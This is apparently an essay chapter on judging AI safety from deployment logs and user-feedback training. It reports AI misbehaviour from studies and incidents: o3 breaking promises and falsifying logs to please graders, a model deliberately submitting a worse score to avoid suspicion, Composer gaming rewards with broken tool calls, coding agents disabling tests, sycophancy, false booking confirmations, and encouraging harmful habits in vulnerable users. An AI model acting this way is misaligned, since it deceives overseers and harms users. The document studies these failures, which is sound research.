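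To interpret a falling rate of flags, reviewers have to record what kind of fault each flag represents. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a similar problem in driverless cars. A car's safety monitor can fail by intervening when it should not, or by failing to intervene when it should, but some logs don't record which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad calculated that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

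A shift in the mixture towards faults that are hard to see is a strong warning, but an unchanged mixture is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, partly because the numbers are small. If there were still 20 scripts in every 100,000 turns, the old monitor would flag 2 of them on average, and about 14% of the time it would flag none by chance. And if the scripts had become so hard to recognise that the monitor caught only 1% of them, the mixture would look the same as if training had fixed the problem.

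### Why earlier clean use counts for less after an update

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. They run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run the program again. They then use reliability growth models to estimate, from the lengthening gaps between failures, how reliable the program has become and how it will improve.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as faults are repaired. Some of a program's many initial faults cause failures much more often than others. These tend to appear first, so engineers repair them first, and each later repair removes a smaller source of failure. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. This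 increase of less than four times required nearly twelve times as much total running time.

Feedback training also addresses faults in order, but it starts with those that produce the most flags (the product rᵢcᵢ in the formula above). A rare fault and a common fault that the monitor seldom catches can produce equally few flags. The standard account of reliability growth assumes that engineers see each failure when it occurs, so any fault they have not yet seen is probably rare. A developer who relies on a monitor cannot assume this. In the invented example, a kind of fault that produces only 2 flags could have occurred 20 or 200 times, depending on its catch rate.

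Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most growth models assume perfect repairs or average out the bad ones, although there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The only way they see to become confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. For an observer with no other information, they give the chance of surviving a further time t after a failure-free period t₀ as

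t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is 50%. Suppose an engineer then changes the program, and the new version has run for 10 hours without failure. If the old version's hours count fully as evidence about the new one, the chance of 1,000 more hours without failure is still about 50%. If they don't count at all, the chance is about 1%.

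How much the old hours should count depends mainly on how sure the assessor is that the change made nothing worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated the most pessimistic estimate consistent with what an assessor knows. Suppose the old system is known to fail on one request in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of doubt falls on a system that always fails, so the expected failure rate is

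0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

This is about a hundred times the old rate. The figure is deliberately extreme, and a few successful tests lower it quickly. In a similar case, where the assessor was only 99% sure that the old system's failure rate was at most one in 1,000, ten successful tests of the new system cut the worst-case estimate from 0.11 to about 0.005. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that simply treating what is known about the old system as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse.

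*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a driverless car's winter driving record counts as evidence of its safety in summer. In its example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter count for as much as about 120 in summer. The car's software stays the same in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

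Updates to a language model are probably harder to account for than repairs to a conventional program. An engineer who repairs a program may be able to point to the lines that changed and argue that the rest works as before. Training can change weights throughout a model, and nobody can yet tell from the weights which behaviours have stayed the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that evidence from earlier versions of machine-learning components is probably unusable in a reliability claim because the models are so hard to explain. That seems too strict for a small update that barely changes behaviour on a wide range of tests, but the developer has to supply those tests.

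A developer that updates its model often can still collect enough new evidence between updates. Cursor can ship a checkpoint every five hours, and a popular coding agent may complete a vast number of turns in that time. Common faults would appear in that record almost immediately if the monitor could detect them. But a monitor that catches 1% of deletion scripts misses the other 99% however many turns it checks, so a "failure-free" record shows only that the monitor raised no flags.

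## Whether models learn what their graders want

To find out whether a model has learned to please its graders, researchers can read its chain of thought at successive points in training. They can also change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Both methods are more direct than counting flags, which cannot show whether a model has learned this. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and hidden aims, have used both on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

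The o3 experiments support two steps of the argument against relying on the behavioural record. The first is that models learn what their overseers look for, and the second is that they then behave, when graded, just like models with the intended aims. However, the experiments examined training on capability tasks rather than on deployment logs.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

OpenAI first made o3 more capable through reinforcement learning, then gave it safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tested checkpoints from the first stage. They used alignment tests, most of which tempt a model to deceive someone or break a rule, and capability tests made of hard engineering tasks. A monitor then searched the chains of thought for what they call metagaming.

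A model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that the task itself does not mention. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In one test, the instructions told o3 not to use code for its calculations. A late checkpoint considered using code anyway, noted that somebody might inspect its tool calls, and decided to obey. A reviewer who saw only its actions would have concluded that it follows instructions. In another test, the model filled in a survey privately and then had to give a copy to a safety board that could refuse it upgrades. It considered giving the board different answers, but reasoned that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets.

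Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because a monitor might catch it misbehaving is metagaming, whether it thinks it is in a test, in training or serving a real user, and whether or not the monitor exists.

During capability training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests, so the habit must have come from something else in the training. On capability tests, o3 never said it was in an alignment test, but metagaming in general became more common on both kinds of test. OpenAI has also seen stated metagaming increase in more recent training runs.

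Later checkpoints were not significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked to. This suggests that training made o3 more inclined to think about evaluation rather than better at recognising it.

In a test called Log Falsification, where the model can falsify records to avoid penalties, metagaming rose steadily over training while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the rise there was not just a result of later checkpoints writing more. The reasoning also depended on what was at stake. In a question-answering test, the model learned that a score above some threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Evaluation awareness increased over training in this version, but not in one where scores below the threshold blocked deployment, which removed that reason.

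This reasoning did not make o3 behave noticeably worse. In the survey test, the model considered more kinds of oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the villainous character that some models adopt after training on bad behaviour, and o3 rarely succeeded in reward hacking during this period. They say metagaming does no harm in itself, and worry about it mainly because a model would need it to evade monitoring.

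Some critics think the concept is confused. Anyone given an ambiguous task has to think about who set it and what they would accept as a good answer, and a model cannot know whether the grading is part of the task until it has thought about the grading. One published transcript shows o3 struggling with a multiple-choice question about whether some text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". A model could hardly answer that without thinking about oversight. Part of the increase may therefore come from a model reading its instructions more carefully. The criticism applies much less to the survey transcript, because a model can understand a request for a copy of some answers without considering whether a lie will be detected.

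### What safety training changed

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the last of these checkpoints with the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. The Impossible Coding Task gives the model a software job that nobody could complete, and the model can either admit this or falsely report success. Metagaming on this task fell slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In the test that gave the model a reason to answer badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

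In Log Falsification, metagaming dropped from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. The training may have been a complete success, with o3 learning to keep honest records for good reasons, or o3 may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which had happened. Like the repaired and masked agents described earlier, the two possible versions of o3 would leave the same record, which here includes the chain of thought.

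OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a similar difficulty. OpenAI and Apollo Research taught o3 to read and reason about rules against scheming before it acted, and its rate of covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results.

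Metagaming is far rarer in real use, at least in what models write. OpenAI searched a sample of its staff's recent conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and confirmed metagaming by hand in about 0.01% of them. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns. The samples involved different models and units, so they don't show in which product metagaming is more common. They do suggest that a test designed to tempt a model is a poor guide to how often it reasons about graders in ordinary use. Both figures exclude any metagaming that the model didn't write down or the monitor missed.

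### From capability training to deployment logs

Metagaming might persist because of how developers use their logs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that when developers turn misconduct caught in deployment into tests, they may keep selecting for reasoning about monitoring, since a model that reasons well about it could do well each time they work to improve the score. OpenAI uses such tests and has become much more cautious about overfitting to them.

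The study did not test this prediction. The increase from 2% to 20.6% occurred during training on capability tasks, and extending that result to feedback training on deployment logs is an inference.

For some ways of training on deployment logs, there are good reasons to infer that models learn what their graders want. When a developer turns user reactions or monitor alerts into rewards, those rewards update the model in the same way as rewards on a coding problem. Whether the grader is a test suite or a person, a model can raise its score by learning what the grader consistently rewards. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 also suggests that a model can absorb the tastes of the people who rate it, although the episode can be explained without assuming that GPT-4o was reasoning about them.

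The inference is weaker for other routes. Supervised fine-tuning on code that programmers accepted teaches a model to imitate those answers, so it has less opportunity to discover its own strategy. Human reviewers disagree with one another and their guidelines can shift, so a model would find it harder to learn what they reward than to learn what passes a program that applies the same rule every time. Human ratings are also scarce, so they may influence the model less than millions of automatic scores. Much of this difference disappears if a developer trains a reward model to imitate the reviewers, because the reward model grades consistently and can score far more answers than people can.

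### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A chain of thought is an unreliable measure of what a model is trying to achieve. The model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, or write about graders at length and then do something unrelated. A more informative measure would be whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed something else about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

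Researchers measure "reward-seeking", the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in deployment, so the idea is very close to evaluator-pleasing. Ordinary tests cannot measure reward-seeking because a grader normally rewards what the developer wants, so a model behaves the same way whether it follows the grader or the developer.

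One solution, which sometimes works, is to write a prompt in which the grader and the user want different things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a late o3 checkpoint that received a request for a random odd number, with stray data indicating that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. But models can also recognise what such prompts are testing. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a model gave the same answer as a model that cares about users would, but its stated reason was that graders would reward it for doing what users wanted.

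The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. They described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers programs with double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A language model expanded this description into memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents, about 4,600 for each party. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model under study on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two parties' preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described only what each party liked and never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example of model behaviour to imitate.

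The researchers needed two parties with opposite preferences because an earlier version of the method, with only one party, had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then given it documents about a European law that required a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. A model that cares only about users could also infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. If the documents say that users want the opposite, that inference can't explain why a model does what the grader rewards.

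The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies,

gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

where R is the share of programs with feature f. Suppose that f is the use of double quotation marks, and that 80% of programs have them when the grader wants them and 30% when the grader doesn't. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and a model that sided with the other party would have a negative one. Since a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, Højmark and colleagues mostly compare log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), instead of the rates themselves.

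The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when users wanted the opposite. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. That may well be right, but it makes a single gap less trustworthy than a comparison of two gaps measured with the same documents.

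### A promise that depended on the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from the capability stage. They first tested morally unimportant features of code, such as the choice of quotation marks, on 14 sets of programming tasks. From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set any two of these other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed much less. If later checkpoints had only been better at absorbing documents, they should have become more responsive to all the parties.

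The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in a test about breaking a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks. The researchers do not know why. The model may have paid less attention to graders on those two sets, or may have failed to recall what it had learned from the documents.

They then applied the method to honesty. In the promise test, the model must explicitly promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, but it can complete its coding task only with that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that insists on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

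| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing the task, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The gap in Log Falsification was also small early in training and large later.

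The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the documents that taught it this also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished at any cost. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that this is because both sets discuss honesty at length, which made it more salient.

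A model built from the late checkpoint kept its word 91% of the time when it believed the grader favoured honesty, while another built from the same checkpoint with the opposite belief did so 13% of the time. A developer who saw only the first model's record would have had no warning of the second's behaviour, except perhaps from the chain of thought. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, considered what the grader would mark as a pass, made the promise, and then used the tool without telling the user.

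Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Both had learned to edit the tests that scored their code. On one minor feature of Python style, how to write a list, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking versions had also become more responsive to a grader's preferences on matters unrelated to the hack they had learned.

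These figures come from a single training run, before safety training, and mostly from short tasks, so they do not show how often the released o3 would break a promise. Fine-tuning on thousands of false documents might also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked for. If the method finds no reward-seeking in another model, the reason could be that the documents were badly written. The o3 results are stronger as evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader, because they compare checkpoints that went through the same procedure.

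Other findings fit this conclusion without proving it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight, even in a model whose training documents never mentioned oversight. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning referred to grading. However, Højmark and colleagues note that a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

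### Thinking about what training will do

A model might want approval for its own sake, or because a bad grade would lead the developer to change it. The contrastive method does not distinguish these motives, since either would lead a model to follow the grader while it believes one is present. The motives could have very different consequences later, because a model with the second would have no reason to please graders who could no longer retrain it.

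To act on the second motive, a model has to recognise that what it does in training affects what it will become. On 15 October 2026, Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, which reports reasoning of this kind in a recent model. A model could use such reasoning to protect good aims as easily as bad ones. Either way, it would choose its answer partly for the effect it expected the answer to have on its training, so graders would be wrong to treat that answer as an ordinary sample of its behaviour.

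Models can also change their behaviour because someone might check it. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model gained access to the correct answers without authorisation. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A grader who saw only the final score would have noticed nothing unusual.

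### Pursuit of approval or leftover habit

Many people who use these models every day don't recognise them in such results. A model that treated every request as a test and looked for the grader would waste much of a programmer's time. It would also be nearly useless for open questions about software design, which have no answer key, yet recent models are good at such questions. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, the evaluation organisation, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Yet some people who use the model daily say they have never seen it cheat.

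One explanation is that training mostly leaves models with fixed habits. Suppose graders favoured phrases that present an answer as honest and thorough. A model might learn to write such phrases everywhere, without any thought of a grader, just as a person might keep a nervous laugh that once pleased a strict parent. To tell a habit from an attempt to win approval, one can check whether the behaviour adapts to new information. If a user says the phrases are irritating, a model seeking the user's approval would drop them. Users often find that a model agrees, explains accurately why the phrases irritate, and then uses them again in the next reply.

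Anthropic's research on its Claude Fable 5 model gives this view some support. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of its grader, the model scored lower in training, so the representation was affecting its behaviour. But according to Anthropic, the effects were mostly superficial. The model mainly showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage.

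The contrastive experiments are hard to explain by habit alone. A model with a fixed habit of breaking promises, or of using double quotation marks, should have kept it whichever set of documents it read. The late o3 checkpoint instead changed its behaviour to suit a grader it had only read about. Some defenders of the habit view accept this. They argue that models pursue a grader's approval when a task looks as though somebody will score it, with a definite goal and an automatic check at the end, and mostly behave sensibly elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues likewise say that reward-seeking can depend on context, and limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much ordinary use looks like a scored task.

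Some programmers think that coding agents cheat on tests a lot. They describe leaving an agent to work until several hundred tests pass, then finding that it reported success after disabling some tests and writing the expected answers into others. They say this happens mainly on long, difficult jobs without supervision, and much less when a person checks in often. If so, whether a task looks graded may matter less than how long it is or how close the model is to the limit of its ability. These explanations are hard to separate using anecdotes, because the tasks in capability training, which are graded, also tend to be long, difficult and unsupervised.

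The distinction between habits and deliberate strategies may also become less sharp as models improve. If a developer trains a model on more varied tasks, a habit that responds to one or two cues may come to respond to dozens, until it adapts almost as well as a deliberate strategy. For now, models seem most likely to have both. The verbal tics look like habits, and the o3 checkpoints were clearly following the grader in at least some coding tasks.

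### What habit and pursuit predict for the record

The two explanations lead to different expectations about the coding agent that deletes users' files. If training on the flags only teaches the agent to ask before it runs a delete command, its rate will probably stay at the 20 deletion scripts per 100,000 turns shown in the earlier table. If the agent pursues approval, the rate could rise to 40 or 92, because it rarely loses marks for scripts.

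The agents would also respond differently if the developer announced that reviewers would start searching users' machines for scripts. An approval-seeking agent that believed the announcement would stop writing scripts before any further training, but it might resume as soon as it concluded that the searches had ended. An agent with a fixed habit would keep writing them until the developer trained it on the results of the searches.

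Habits are easier to find in a record because they appear in both graded and ungraded sessions. If an agent habitually writes overconfident summaries, the stored logs already contain them, and a new reviewer could find the fault by comparing each summary with the test results. This would not work with an agent that is careful whenever it expects a reviewer to look, because the logs that reviewers see would contain accurate summaries. The developer would need sessions in which the agent did not expect a check, or would have to change what the agent believed about the grader, as the o3 researchers did.

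If models switch between the two modes according to the task, the average over all sessions can be misleading. Suppose a developer reviews 99,000 short conversations, of which 0.1% contain a serious fault, and 1,000 long unattended jobs, of which 20% do. Combined, 299 of the 100,000 sessions contain a serious fault, or about 0.3%. If customers came to trust the agent and half of its sessions became long jobs, the rate would rise to about 10% without any change in the model.

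## Whether the reward favours looking good

The argument's second step is that training strengthens whatever scores well. The most direct tests of this step come from products that developers trained on real users' reactions. The developers recorded those reactions, and in several cases they also found out what the model had started doing to get them.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer. Jackson and colleagues published an account of Composer's training on 26 March 2026. In each five-hour cycle, the company takes billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, calculates new weights and runs the new checkpoint through a suite of tests. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor ships the new checkpoint. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the model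 that Cursor is updating. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions with real users. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor measures the quality of an agent's work. Cursor tracks how much of the agent's code is still in the user's project after fixed intervals, a figure it calls the keep rate. It also has a language model read what the user writes next. Cursor treats a pasted error report as a reliable sign that the agent failed, and a request for the next feature as a strong sign that it succeeded.

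These measures are probably better than a thumbs-up button, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to work with it later. However, Cursor also derives its rewards from users' responses and the agent's edits, so the gains mainly show that training increased what it rewarded. Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when this happened in a way Cursor did not want.

### Two faults that improved the figures

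Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. At first, Cursor discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to send broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a low reward for those tasks.

Suppose Composer attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 80, a recorded success rate of 80%. It then starts sending broken calls on 15 of the 20 tasks it would have failed, and the pipeline discards those examples. The record now contains 80 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 94%, but users have no more working code than before. A reviewer could check every entry in the record without finding the fault, because the evidence is in the examples Cursor discarded. The police forces Campbell described improved their figures in much the same way when they failed to record complaints.

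Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company noticed it, but Heule and Katz describe a Cursor alert that could reveal such a fault. The alert goes off when a tool's errors rise well above their usual level for a particular model, and it can count broken calls even if the training pipeline discards them.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that asking never stopped being worthwhile. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

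This fault would also have improved the keep rate. Suppose Composer makes 80 safe edits, of which users keep 72, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 8. The keep rate is 80%. If Composer asks a question instead of making each risky edit, the rate rises to 90%, but users lose 8 edits they would have kept. Replacing just four or five of the risky edits would raise the rate by 2.1% to 2.6%, about the size of the gain Cursor reported for Composer 1.5. There is no evidence that this caused the reported gain, but a keep rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent chose not to edit.

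Declining to act is sometimes the right lesson. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe an earlier system that suggests code as a programmer types. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

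0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. After training with a more complicated reward, the system made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, which means that users accepted about as many suggestions as before with fewer interruptions. Here the record and the conduct improved together. The reward also had a built-in limit on silence, since the model lost out if it withheld a suggestion that the user would probably have accepted. Composer's reward had no such limit on questions.

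Tests designed by staff can have similar gaps. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model that learned mainly in simulated coding sessions. The model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to correct such behaviour. Cursor also tests whether the model edits code when a user has only asked a question. An agent that asked needless questions would probably do well on that test, because it favours restraint. To detect this, Cursor would need to compare the result with its tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it completes the work.

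### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta's experiments with its own chatbot show more clearly how a model's behaviour changes as user approval is given more weight in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which of the chatbot's replies users would mark with a heart. About one reply in 1,000 receives one.

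Hearts seemed to be a good measure. Users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to remain active in their second week. The researchers also used the reward model to score ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly on hearts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts, and its scores generally rose and fell with helpfulness scores.

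Han and colleagues then trained three models that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts. They tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model trained on the judgements of expert annotators. It fell as hearts rose, although the two had previously been positively correlated. The reward model for hearts still correctly predicted which chatbot would receive more hearts, so a developer who checked only that prediction would have found nothing wrong.

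Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. Both retrained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The most heavily trained one repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The researchers found this by reading the model's replies, which they say is impossible to scale.

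The goodbyes explain only a little of the increase in hearts. For every 100,000 replies, the most heavily trained model received about 28 more hearts than the baseline and wrote about 2,080 more replies containing "bye". If those replies still earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about 2 of the extra 28. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may have preferred the new tone, so the increase may not all have been reward hacking. But Meta could not tell from the hearts alone how much of it was a real improvement.

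### Flattery that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI made a sycophantic update of GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. Within days, the company published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitting that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI published a second, longer explanation on 2 May. The update had included changes to memory and fresher data as well as the reward based on thumbs ratings, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers.

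A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

frank: 8 − 3w

flattering: 6 + 3w

The frank reply earns the higher reward when w is below one third. Above that, training reinforces the flattering reply, although both signals still measure what they did before.

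OpenAI's standard tests of the new model, including tests of its behaviour, generally looked good before release, and so did the trial on real users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that the chosen version, known inside the company as HH, stood out among the handful tried on users, who preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users too readily, in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

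OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and had not asked its hands-on testers to look for it specifically. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had only a few specialists' impressions to weigh against the favourable measurements. It released the update and later said that this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. Users complained almost immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to quantify and user trials look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models earlier.

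The recorded measures improved while the model's conduct got worse, as we would expect from step 2. We can't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and it described its diagnosis as an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They write that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

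Users identified the crude flattery of HH in a weekend. GG, the version that OpenAI then restored as ChatGPT's default model, was also sycophantic, but more mildly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The opposite happened when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A developer who relied on user approval might have judged GPT-5's better behaviour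 to be a regression.

### From simulated users to real ones

Researchers had anticipated some of these problems. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on feedback from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a user asked an assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

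The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant began to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travellers might never recognise this as manipulation, whereas they would eventually discover that a confirmation was false.

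In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use. Only 2% of users rated replies that encouraged the habit highly, and the background descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice, so the average quality of its conversations would have looked fine. It also scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When all users were open to manipulation, adding ordinary safety data to the training improved models' scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

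These experiments showed that such behaviour can develop, but not how common it would be in a real product. Williams and colleagues wrote the situations and the simulated users' tastes themselves, and conceded that some of their set-ups were unrealistic. Research with human evaluators gave the concern more support. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the reward instead depended on whether an answer was correct, accuracy improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the model had no incentive to explain its answers convincingly.

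In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later analysed more than 500,000 interactions that real users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted on the advice or adopted the model's judgement, often with expressions of regret, but it stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

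The study did not train a model on these ratings, so it shows only the direction in which such training might change a model's behaviour. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer to the same question. Even so, a developer who used the thumbs data alone would reward some conversations that users later regretted and others that misled users without their noticing.

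Combining user approval with other signals may remove much of this pressure. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an AI model to take over a person's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model choose from larger and larger sets of these answers. The proportion of chosen answers that took over the person's judgement hardly changed. The reward model neither encouraged this behaviour, as raw user ratings might, nor reliably discouraged it.

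### Which exploits become bug reports

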